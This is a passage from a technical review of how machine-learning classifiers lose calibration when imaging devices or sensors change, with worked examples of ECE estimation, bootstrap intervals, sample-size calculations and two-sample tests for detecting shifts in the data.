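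Among the three collections, Raabin produced the highest ECE for 13 of the 15 networks, between 0.31 and 0.63. Its makers took the images with a smartphone mounted on an Olympus microscope. Every network also classified Raabin less well than MLL23, which Sharma and Tapadiva describe as the furthest from the source. The phone camera may well be part of the reason, but Raabin's laboratory, patients and staining differ too, and the study has no images of Raabin cells from a second camera.

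The source ECE of 0.004 is probably too low. Sharma and Tapadiva split the source collection by image because the public data do not consistently identify patients, so cells from the same patient and slide could appear in both the training and the test images. A test on new patients from the same device would probably have given a higher ECE, and some of the apparent drift would then not be due to the equipment. Even so, an error of 0.35 on the new collections is far too large for a user to rely on the reported confidence.

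Pretraining on images from the new equipment did not prevent the failure either. DinoBloom's pretraining data included all three new collections, without cell labels, but the largest DinoBloom network still fell from a macro-F1 of 0.997 on the source to 0.385 on Raabin. This was apparently because the classifier itself had been trained only on the source images.

### Retinal photographs

The evidence on glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, is similar but even harder to attribute to the camera. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi (2026) trained six models on each of four public collections of retinal photographs, then tested them on held-out images from the same collection and on the other three. They repeated the training with five random seeds and used no images from the other collections for tuning.

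The best model combined features from a neural network with hand-designed texture measures and passed them to a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees. Its average accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.57 on the other collections, and its AUC from 0.90 to 0.58. An AUC of 0.58 is only slightly better than guessing, so even if recalibration corrected the probabilities, they would give little more information about an individual patient than the disease rate does.

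On its source collections, the random forest had an average ECE of 0.16, the lowest of the six models. On the other collections, the lowest ECE was 0.25, from a network first trained to remove noise from images, so the random forest's ECE must have risen by at least 0.09. The model with the best ranking also no longer had the most reliable probabilities.

Differences in disease rate alone could account for much of the drift. About 26% of the images in the ORIGA collection show glaucoma, compared with 73% in the Hillel Yaffe collection. Suppose a model calibrated on ORIGA gives an image a 50% probability of glaucoma. If the disease rate were the only difference between the collections, the correct probability for that image in the Hillel Yaffe collection would be 89%.

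Alhasson and colleagues also list differences in cameras, image quality, annotation and cropping. Two of the collections show mainly the optic disc, where the nerve enters the eye, and the other two show more of the retina. Even the ECE of 0.16 on the source collections may come from the training rather than image quality, because the training gave the rarer class extra weight, which pushes the probabilities away from the real disease rate. Transfer was much harder between some pairs of collections than others, and sometimes harder in one direction than in the other. A clinic therefore cannot use the average over all twelve transfers to predict the effect of replacing its camera.

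### Satellites and simulated degradation

Outside medicine, researchers have often measured whether a model remains accurate on new sensors without checking its confidence. In a paper also titled *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) searched 152 papers on foundation models for satellite and aerial images and found none that reported a calibration metric such as ECE. Where the word "calibration" appeared in those papers, it referred to calibration of the sensor. The EarthShift benchmark tests such models on new regions, sensors and dates, but measures only accuracy.

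Lehmann and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment on 16 networks. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from ordinary photographs, and the last was a baseline with random filters. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of each network for four datasets, which cover tasks such as recognising land use. They then degraded the test images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, each in five grades of severity. For sensor noise, they replaced a pixel value $x$ with

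$$\tilde x=\frac{\mathrm{Poisson}(\eta x)}{\eta}+\sigma\varepsilon$$

The first term simulates the randomness of light and has variance $x/\eta$. The second term, in which $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal random variable, simulates electronic noise. Lowering $\eta$ corresponds to collecting less light, and halving it doubles the variance of the first term. A shorter exposure in an ordinary camera has much the same effect, while a longer exposure on a moving platform causes blur. The simulations roughly indicate the effects exposure settings can have, although they did not involve changing the settings on a real camera.

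| Test images | Mean accuracy | ECE of the 16 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | group averages from 0.034 to 0.039 |
| Motion blur, grade 3 | 0.66 | below 0.2 for 13 networks |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 0.34 | above 0.2 for 15 networks |
| Sensor noise, grade 3 | 0.15 | above 0.6 for 7 networks |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 0.15 | from 0.32 to 0.82 |

Almost all the miscalibration was overconfidence. Declining to answer the 10% of images with the lowest confidence, which normally removes many mistakes, barely raised accuracy at the highest grades because many wrong answers were confident. A temperature fitted on 400 clean images did not help either. Under grade 3 cloud, it changed the satellite networks' average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403.

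Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues had already benchmarked methods for estimating classifiers' uncertainty under dataset shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). According to Lehmann and colleagues, the benchmark found that temperature scaling worked well on data like those used to fit it but often failed under even a moderate shift. The blood-cell results show the same failure on real collections.

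A network's calibration on clean images barely predicted its calibration on degraded ones. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the networks by ECE in each condition and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. Tau between clean images and grade 3 cloud was 0.07. The best-calibrated network also depended on the type of damage. Swin-Tiny, a network trained on photographs, had the lowest ECE under grade 3 cloud, at 0.09. Its ECE was also 0.09 under grade 3 motion blur, but it ranked in the middle. ViT-L/16 had an ECE of 0.04 on the blurred images, about the same as the average for clean images.

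Networks that had learned from satellite images had a higher average ECE than the others under every type and grade of degradation, although accuracy and ECE on clean images were nearly the same. Their embeddings also changed less when the images were degraded. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this smaller change gives the classifier too little sign of the damage to lower its confidence, even though the embeddings have lost as much information about the class as those of the other networks. Tian and colleagues' explanation is similar: embeddings stay long while their angles become less informative.

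The evidence for it is a correlation across a small number of networks, with a clear exception. Panopticon, a satellite network designed to accept images from any sensor, made the fewest confident errors even though its embeddings also changed little. The two groups of networks also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. The satellite networks had mostly trained on cropped, flipped or masked images, while training on photographs commonly includes blurred and recoloured images, which could have prepared the photograph-trained networks for this test.

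### Simulations and real device changes

Simulated damage has the advantage over separate collections of keeping the scene and label exactly the same, but it is not a change of device. Clouds, for example, can obscure the scene whichever instrument is used. Noise and blur are closer to what equipment does, but replacing a real device also changes the colour response, resolution and processing at the same time.

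The experimenter also chooses how severe the simulated damage is. According to Lehmann and colleagues, the models in EarthShift lost roughly 15% to 20% of their performance under real changes of region, sensor and date. In the simulations, grade 3 motion blur reduced average accuracy by about 21%, from 0.84 to 0.66, while grade 3 noise reduced it by 82%. If real changes of satellite sensor are more like the blur, an ECE below 0.2 is more realistic than one of 0.6 or more. This is only a rough comparison, because the benchmarks use different tasks and networks, and two shifts with the same loss of accuracy can affect confidence quite differently. Still, it suggests caution in using the worst simulated results to predict how a model will do on a new instrument.

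All of these experiments used images. Lidar, microphones and wearable sensors produce different signals and fail in different ways, such as missing returns, background sound or a loose strap, so there is no reason to expect the same ECE values for models that use them.

### Which types of scan suffer most

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, compared several kinds of medical scan under one protocol, but they measured AUC, not calibration. They split each of seven public datasets in two by scanner manufacturer, trained a network on one part and tested it on held-out patients from both, repeating every experiment ten times. When the manufacturer changed, the AUC fell on average by 0.097 for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. They attribute the difference to MRI operators being able to vary many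 more settings, which directly affect the contrast between tissues, whereas CT is much more standardised.

The ranking of MRI and X-ray by average loss in AUC depends heavily on one result. A network trained to detect prostate tumours on Siemens scanners fell from an AUC of 0.79 to 0.51, no better than chance, on scanners from other manufacturers. Without that case, the average loss for MRI would be 0.034, about half the loss for X-ray. The X-ray figure comes from a single dataset, in which the AUC fell by 0.12 in one direction of transfer and by 0.02 in the other. Most of the changes were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The patients also differed between manufacturers, so the scanner may not explain all of the loss.

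CT gave the smallest and most consistent losses. In one dataset, used to predict from scans whether throat tumours were related to a papillomavirus, the AUC rose by about 0.01 or less when the manufacturer changed. Changing the CT manufacturer therefore looks less risky for ranking cases than changing the MRI manufacturer, at least with the networks in this study.

The order may differ for calibration. A scanner that shifts or stretches the values a network uses can ruin its probabilities without changing the AUC, as in the one-feature model. The researchers also standardised the grey values of all images before training, which may have removed some of the differences between scanners. A hospital that feeds unstandardised MRI scans to a model could therefore see larger errors in confidence than it would expect from the AUC results. The small loss in AUC for CT is not evidence that a CT model's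 confidence stays accurate on another manufacturer's scanner.

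## Measuring calibration on a new device with labelled cases

Published results are a poor guide to a model's calibration error on any particular device, so whoever installs the model has to measure it on a sample of cases recorded with the new device. Each case needs its true label and the model's confidence.

### Choosing the cases

Paired scans, in which the old and new devices image the same case, make the best sample. A pathology laboratory can get them by running 200 old slides through its new scanner and reusing the existing labels. But a hospital usually can't repeat a CT examination just to test software, since each scan exposes the patient to radiation.

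The next best choice is a series of consecutive cases, which preserves the local disease rate and the usual share of difficult images. *Tailored for Real-World*, a test of a system that classifies skin biopsies, took this approach at three new laboratories. Each laboratory chose a date range and scanned every case it received in that period, about 5,000 slides.

A consecutive series may contain very few diseased cases. The tester can add more diseased cases and correct for the surplus with weights if the share of each class in the clinic is known. Suppose half the sample has tumours, but only 10% of the clinic's patients do. Each tumour case gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in every average, and each other case gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weights are valid only if the tester picked cases at random within each class, and they reduce precision. With 100 cases of each class, the weighted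 average of all 200 is roughly as precise as an unweighted average of 122. The tester can instead weight the cases to match the disease rate at the source hospital, which removes the effect of prevalence and comes closer to showing the effect of the device.

### Fixing the threshold

Many models trigger an action, such as recalling a woman for further tests, when a probability passes a threshold. The tester should fix this threshold before seeing the results, because a threshold chosen to suit the test sample will look better on that sample than on later patients.

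In mammography, a threshold set on one vendor's machines can give very different results on another's. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested three AI systems on images from Philips and GE machines. When the researchers set the threshold on Philips images and applied it to GE images, the first system's cancer detection rate fell by 30% and its false positive rate by 78%. When they did the reverse, the system's detection rate rose by 33%, but its false positive rate rose by 442%. The women at the different sites were similar in age, breast density and cancer rate, so the researchers do not think differences between patients were the main cause.

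Even the same machine may need a new threshold after a software update. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a regional UK programme where the vendor's preset threshold produced a recall rate of 48.3%. A locally chosen threshold lowered the rate to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the rate.

### Reporting each device separately

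Pooling the results from several devices can hide calibration errors on each one. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on 100 images from each of two scanners. It is correct on 90 images from the first scanner and 70 from the second. The pooled accuracy is 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero, although the ECE on each scanner is 0.10.

In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fitted a single temperature to a pool of photographs with 76 conditions, most of them types and grades of artificial damage. The calibration of individual conditions was much worse than the pooled reliability diagram suggested. They therefore propose computing the ECE for each source of data separately and averaging the results with equal weights. Even this average can hide one bad device among many good ones, so a report should also give the ECE for each device.

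The same problem arises with other kinds of groups. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) evaluates a model that answers questions with different numbers of options. The model's pooled ECE on 1,065 questions was 0.073, but the average over groups was 0.143. The model was underconfident by 0.05 on questions with three to five options, which made up most of the sample, and overconfident by 0.22 on those with eleven or more. Some of the difference between the two ECE figures may be due to chance, because the average gives small groups as much weight as large ones and ECE tends to be too high in small samples.

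### How chance inflates ECE

Suppose a laboratory tests a model on 200 images from a new scanner and gets the results in this table. The last column shows how much each group would add to the ECE on average if the model were perfectly calibrated.

| Images | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE | Contribution from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.009 |
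| 60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |
| All 200 | | | | **0.105** | **0.033** |

A perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 0.033 on such a sample. If its confidence is $c$ on $m$ images, its accuracy on them varies around $c$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{c(1-c)/m}$. The average distance from $c$, ignoring the sign, is about 0.8 times that:

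$$E\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}-c\bigr|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{m}}$$

For the 40 images at 0.60, this comes to 0.06. The ECE uses absolute gaps, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel across groups. Smaller groups increase the chance contribution. Splitting each group in the table into four equal parts would double it to 0.067.

The laboratory can't correct the ECE by subtracting 0.033 from 0.105, because the bias is smaller when the true gaps are large. If the true gap is 0.15, chance raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it, so the errors average out. If the accuracies in the table were exact, new samples of 200 images would have an average ECE of about 0.118, only 0.013 too high. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, likewise found in simulations that the bias grew as the true error shrank.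 ECE is therefore least reliable for models that are nearly calibrated.

Sample size also affects ECE estimates in real data. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, repeatedly drew subsets of different sizes from the same 771 test items. The mean ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500, and its standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The standard deviation for 500 items understates how much ECE would vary between independent samples of that size, because two subsets of 500 drawn from only 771 items share most of their items.

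The bias may also differ from one model to another, which *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) warns makes their ECEs hard to compare. The same problem arises when comparing one model's ECE on two devices if they have different numbers of test cases, or if the model's confidence scores are distributed differently on them.

### Estimators with less bias

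The simplest improvement is to form groups with equal numbers of cases instead of equal ranges of confidence. Neural networks often give most images a confidence near 1, so with equal ranges most images fall into the top group and the other groups contain only a few. Roelofs and colleagues found that using groups with equal numbers of cases reduced the bias of every grouped estimator they tested.

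A *debiased* estimator subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance is expected to produce:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\left[\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2-\frac{\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{|B_m|-1}\right]$$

The square root of the result is a typical gap between confidence and accuracy that gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. In the 200-image example it is 0.106, compared with 0.119 without the correction. The group at 0.60 confidence now contributes a negative amount, which offsets chance contributions from other groups. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that, with 100 groups on CIFAR-10, this kind of estimator came much closer to the true error than the uncorrected one.

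Roelofs and colleagues also propose a *sweep* estimator, which splits the cases into as many equal-sized groups as possible while accuracy still rises with confidence from each group to the next. It had less bias than the debiased estimator on models with realistic errors, but more on perfectly calibrated ones. It assumes that any dip in accuracy is due to chance, which is reasonable for data like the training data. On a new device a dip may be real, for example if the scanner produces an artefact that the model confidently mistakes for disease. The debiased estimator doesn't need this assumption.

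A newer approach avoids groups altogether. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, split the test cases into five parts and use four of them to fit a function that corrects the model's probabilities. They then check on the fifth part whether the corrections point in the right direction, and repeat this for each part. For a two-class model, each held-out case contributes

$$\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\hat g(p)-p\bigr)\,(y-p)$$

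where $p$ is the model's probability, $\hat g(p)$ the corrected one and $y$ the true label, 0 or 1. If the correction lowers a probability that really was too high, the contribution is positive on average. A correction in the wrong direction makes it negative, so a poor fit pulls the estimate down. The average result is therefore at most the true calibration error, although a single estimate can exceed it by chance. The same method can estimate overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

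In tests where the true calibration error was known, most of the estimators that were fitted and evaluated on the same cases overestimated it for 69% to 98% of samples. The versions of V-ECE did so for 13% to 34%. The tests used two-class models of tabular data, with at least 915 test cases each, and many of the models were already well calibrated. V-ECE's advantage is therefore less certain on 200 images from a new scanner.

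### Intervals

An estimate for a new device needs an interval, usually computed with the *bootstrap*. The tester draws 200 cases from the sample with replacement, recomputes the measure, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. In the example, this gives an interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.17 for the ECE.

The bootstrap does not remove the bias of ECE. It treats the observed accuracies as the true ones and adds more chance variation, so the average ECE of the bootstrap samples is about 0.118. Even for a well-calibrated model, the interval would nearly always lie above zero, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of miscalibration.

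The tester can instead simulate a perfectly calibrated model by keeping the 200 confidences and randomly marking each answer correct with probability equal to its confidence. Only about one simulated sample in twenty has an ECE above 0.06, so the measured 0.105 is strong evidence that the model is miscalibrated on this scanner. The tester can also report the mean confidence minus the accuracy, which chance does not bias upward or downward. In the example this difference is also 0.105, with a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.17. It can miss miscalibration when overconfidence on some cases cancels underconfidence on others. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives an interval for the squared measure that allows for its unusual behaviour near zero. In the paper's experiments, this interval was more powerful than resampling methods.

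The bootstrap should resample whole patients or specimens, because several images of the same patient are not independent. This choice can greatly change the width of the confidence interval. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) tested a terrain classifier for search-and-rescue robots on 52 simulated and 72 real images, cut into thousands of small patches. The classifier's ECE was 0.018 higher on the real images than on the simulated ones. Resampling patches gave a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.032 for this change, which suggests that the ECE did rise. Resampling whole images gave an interval of −0.022 to 0.059, so the change could have been zero. With paired scans, the tester should resample specimens and keep all the scans of each one together.

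### How many cases

The number of cases depends on the size of the error the tester wants to detect. Suppose a model claims 90% confidence, and the clinic wants to know if the true accuracy is only 80%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the error, the standard formula for a one-sided test gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.90\times0.10}+0.842\sqrt{0.80\times0.20}}{0.90-0.80}\right)^2\approx 69$$

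To detect an accuracy of 85% instead, the clinic would need about 250 cases, all with a reported confidence of about 90%. If the model reports that confidence on one image in three, collecting 69 such cases takes about 200 images, and each device needs its own set.

Checking calibration across the whole range of confidences takes many more cases. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, samples of fewer than 500 cases were enough to reliably detect only calibration errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000.

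Medical statisticians usually measure sample size in *events*, meaning cases with the disease or outcome the model predicts. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. In a screening programme where 1% of women have cancer, 100 events means 10,000 consecutive examinations. Even this may be too few to measure calibration. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found in simulations that neither 100 nor 200 events always gave precise estimates, and in one example a precise calibration slope required 531. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulated samples of 100 patients, with about 43 events each, for a model that was perfectly calibrated by construction, and the calibration curves still scattered widely around the diagonal.

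A study of aortic aneurysms shows what happens when a test sample is split by vendor without enough patients. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal deep learning model for predicting impending rupture*, trained a model on CT scans and clinical measurements to identify patients whose aneurysm was about to burst. They tested it on 33 later patients and reported the ECE for each make of scanner:

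| Scanner | Patients | With impending rupture | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon | 3 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Neusoft | 5 | 0 | 0.213 |
| Philips | 9 | 2 | 0.219 |
| GE | 16 | 9 | 0.206 |

Cheng and colleagues describe the calibration as acceptable in all subgroups, but these numbers cannot support any conclusion about a scanner. None of the five Neusoft patients had an impending rupture, so if the ECE compares predicted and observed risk, 0.213 is the mean predicted risk. If five patients each had a true risk of 21%, there would be a 30% chance that none of them had an impending rupture. The GE result is hardly more informative. A perfectly calibrated model that sorted 16 patients into four groups of four, each with a predicted risk of 20% or 80%, would still have an average ECE of about 0.16.

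*Image-Level Data Augmentation for Radiomics-Based Classification* handles a similar shortage more carefully. Its researchers trained a model on 42 patients scanned on GE machines and tested it on 13 scanned on Siemens machines. The AUC was 0.88, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00. They call the analysis exploratory and don't claim that the model works on other scanners.

### Choosing the measure

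The right measure depends on how people will use the model's output, and the tester should choose it before the test. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM-AI)*, a reporting guideline for orthopaedic research, calls for researchers to report all the measures they specified in advance, with confidence intervals.

Ordinary ECE, also called top-label ECE, is suitable if users see only the predicted class and its confidence. If they use the probability of a particular disease, top-label ECE can miss serious errors. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia with 80% confidence for 100 patients and is correct for 70, and predicts no pneumonia with 80% confidence for another 100 and is correct for 90. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence, so the top-label ECE is zero. *Per-class ECE* compares the predicted probability of each class with how often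 that class occurs. In this example, pneumonia occurs in 70% of the patients given an 80% probability of it and 10% of those given a 20% probability, so the per-class ECE is 0.10. With many rare classes, most of the predicted probabilities are close to zero, and their tiny gaps can lower the average and hide larger ones.

The Brier score is useful for paired scans. The tester can subtract each specimen's score on the old device from its score on the new one, then average the differences to see whether the probabilities have become worse overall. Pairing the scans largely cancels the variation in how difficult the specimens are.

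The calibration intercept and slope show what kind of error the model makes. The intercept is the constant that best fits the outcomes when added to every log-odds. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* explains that a negative intercept means the probabilities are too high on average. Medical studies apply both measures to the probability of disease, but the measures also work for confidence if the outcome is whether the answer was correct. With that outcome, the intercept in the 200-image example is about −0.74 (95% interval −1.1 to −0.4) and the slope is about 0.38 (95% interval 0.1 to 0.7). Confidence is therefore too high on average and too extreme, although 200 images are too few to estimate the slope precisely.

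ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a model that judges from images whether a robot has completed its task. Its ECE rose from 0.032 on recordings of the SO-101 robot to 0.148 in unseen settings, where it often gave successful attempts too low a probability. A reliability diagram shows the direction of such errors, so each device should have its own.

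When the model's output triggers an action, *net benefit* measures calibration where it affects decisions. With $N$ patients and a threshold probability $p_t$, it is

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{N}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Choosing a threshold of 20% means accepting up to four false alarms to find one sick patient, so net benefit counts each false alarm as a loss of a quarter of a true positive. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children* used net benefit to compare models with treating every patient or treating none.

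Net benefit can fall while the AUC stays the same, as it does with the scanner that adds 1 to every reading. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and the model is calibrated for that rate on the old scanner. At a threshold of 20%, it flags 168 sick and 127 healthy patients, for a net benefit of 0.168 − 0.127/4 = 0.136. On the new scanner, it flags 195 sick and 400 healthy patients, and the net benefit falls to 0.095, while the AUC is still 0.92. The loss is equivalent to missing 41 more sick patients among the 1,000 with no change in false alarms.

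### When a model stops answering

A model can have a very low ECE because it gives no answer on difficult images. Argüello Ron and colleagues tested a YOLO detector, which marks objects and surfaces in an image, as well as the terrain classifier. The detector's ECE fell from 0.448 on simulated images to 0.035 on photographs of a real disaster-training arena, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 98.5%.

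The detector labelled 6.0% of the pixels in the simulated images but only 1.0% in the photographs, even with a confidence threshold of 0.001. Accuracy and ECE covered only the pixels it labelled, so for the photographs both came from a few easy areas where it was nearly always right. The photographs still supplied more than 200,000 scored pixels, so the problem was not visible from the sample size.

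Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend reporting what share of the image a model labels, along with its accuracy and ECE. The same applies to a medical model that rejects poor-quality images. If it accepts 190 of 200 slides from the old scanner but only 120 from the new one, the two ECEs are calculated on different sets of slides. With paired scans, the tester can compare the ECE on slides the model accepted from both scanners and report the rejected slides separately.

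## Testing for a shift when the new device has no labels

A new scanner can produce thousands of images within weeks, but their labels may depend on biopsies or follow-up visits that take months. Until the labels arrive, a tester can use the images to check whether the data have changed. Judging whether the change has harmed calibration also requires an assumption about how the new device differs from the old one.

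Testers use a *two-sample test* to check whether the data have changed. They take a sample of images from each device and calculate how often two samples from the same distribution would differ at least as much as these two do. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, they conclude that the distributions differ. Images contain too many pixels to compare directly, so the common tests first reduce each image to a smaller set of numbers, such as an embedding or the model's probabilities.

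### The kernel test

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures whether images from the same device resemble each other more than images from different devices do. The tester passes $m$ source images and $n$ new images through a network to get embeddings $h_i$ and $h'_j$. A function called a kernel then scores the similarity of any two embeddings. The usual choice is

$$k(u,v)=e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/(2s^2)}$$

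which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. Testers often base the scale $s$ on the typical distance between the embeddings. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the source sample, plus the average within the new sample, minus twice the average between them:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(h_i,h_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(h'_i,h'_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(h_i,h'_j)$$

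Suppose each embedding is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1, and the new device adds 1 to every value. With $s=1$, the average similarity is 0.577 within each device and 0.489 between them, so the squared MMD is about 0.18. If the devices were identical, it would be zero on average.

To judge whether the measured MMD could be due to chance, the tester pools the embeddings, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the MMD and repeats this 999 times. If $b$ of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1+b)/1000$. Related images must be kept together, because shuffling them separately would cause too many false alarms. A mammography examination, for example, usually has four images, which should be shuffled as a unit.

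### Training a classifier to tell the devices apart

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a test whose result is easier to interpret. The tester labels each source image 0 and each new image 1, with equal numbers of both, and splits the images at random into a training set and a test set. The tester then trains a classifier on the training set to predict which device produced an image, and measures its accuracy on the test set. If both devices produce the same distribution of images, no classifier can do better than 50% on average.

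In that case, the accuracy on $n$ test images has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1/(4n)}$. An accuracy of 0.60 on 200 held-out images, half from each device, is therefore

$$\frac{0.60-0.50}{\sqrt{1/(4\times200)}}\approx 2.8$$

standard errors above chance. If the devices did not differ, a result this high would occur in about three tests in a thousand.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the chance of detecting a real difference. With 200 test images and a 5% risk of a false alarm, a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.60 would detect the difference in 89% of tests, but one with a true accuracy of 0.55 would detect it in only 41%. Raising that 41% to 80% would take about 620 test images. All the images of one patient must go into the same set, because otherwise the classifier could identify the device just by recognising the patient.

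Accuracy ignores how sure the classifier was of each answer, so the test may waste some information. Ramdas (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, analysed a simple case with normal distributions. The test's power grew with sample size at the best possible rate, but it may be a constant factor lower than a direct test's. Some researchers therefore compare the classifier's average logit on the two samples instead of using its accuracy.

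The accuracy also sets a minimum on how different the devices are. The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,\lvert P(A)-Q(A)\rvert$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let $P$ describe images from the source device and $Q$ images from the new one, and let $A$ be the set of images that the classifier attributes to the new device. With equal numbers from both devices, the accuracy $a$ is the average of the share of new images inside $A$ and the share of source images outside it:

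$$a=\tfrac12\bigl[Q(A)+1-P(A)\bigr]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl[Q(A)-P(A)\bigr]\le\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Rearranging gives $\mathrm{TV}\ge 2a-1$, so a true accuracy of 0.60 implies a distance of at least 0.20. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves the same inequality by starting from the best possible classifier.

An accuracy measured on 200 images is itself uncertain. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) allows for this by subtracting a multiple of the standard error. If the classifier is correct on 60 of 100 images from each device, the 95% lower bound is

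$$0.60+0.60-1-1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.24}{100}+\frac{0.24}{100}}\approx0.09$$

There is no matching upper bound, so a low accuracy does not prove that the devices are alike. A poor classifier can have an accuracy near 0.50 even on devices whose images do not overlap at all.

### Testing the model's own outputs

The cheapest test needs no new network. The tester runs the diagnostic model on both samples and compares the probabilities it gives to each class, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution curves $F_c$ and $F'_c$ for class $c$:

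$$D_c=\sup_p\,\lvert F_c(p)-F'_c(p)\rvert$$

With five classes there are five tests, so the tester reports a shift only if at least one p-value is below 1%, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%. Two-sample tests that used a pretrained classifier to reduce the data's dimensionality performed best across the shifts tested in *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018).

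Output tests have done less well on medical images. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared the three kinds of test on 130,486 retinal photographs in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. To imitate a change in acquisition, they drew one sample from photographs of all usable quality grades and the other only from the lowest of those grades. The next table gives the share of repeated trials in which each of two tests detected this difference, with 1,000 training images from each group.

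| Test images from each group | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier test, images of 512 × 512 pixels | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Classifier test, images of 96 × 96 pixels | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Kernel test, images of 96 × 96 pixels | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

The kernel test used small images because full-size ones needed too much memory, but the classifier test beat it even on small images. The output test was weaker than the classifier test for most shifts, but it worked well when one sample contained only patients with other eye diseases, perhaps because those diseases affected the model's predictions. Photographs too poor for diagnosis were much easier to detect, and the classifier test found them every time with 100 training images and about 50 test images from each group.

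*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* includes an experiment on real differences between scanners. It varied the mix of six mammography scanners in the test sample and compared the sample with 1,000 reference examinations. With 250 test examinations, the output test detected 25% of the shifts. A kernel test on embeddings detected at least 80%, whichever network produced the embeddings, as long as it had had some training.

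The two studies disagree about the kernel test, probably because they used it differently. Koch and colleagues trained a kernel for each comparison. The mammography researchers used a fixed kernel on embeddings from existing networks, and it worked best with networks trained without labels, including one trained only on ordinary photographs. They did not run a classifier test because it requires training a new network for every sample, so the studies don't show which of the two tests would detect a new scanner with fewer images.

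### Telling a new scanner from new patients

The same kernel test also detected changes in the patient mix. With 250 chest X-rays and embeddings from networks trained without labels, it detected 85% of changes in the share of women. An alarm after a scanner replacement may therefore be caused by a change in the patient mix instead of the new scanner.

The model's outputs alone can't always show whether the scanner or the disease rate has changed. In the one-feature pneumonia model, a scanner that adds 1 to every reading raises the share of patients classified as sick from 50% to 74%. The old scanner would also give 74% if the disease rate rose from 50% to 85%, so someone who assumed that the scanner hadn't changed would wrongly conclude that the disease rate had risen.

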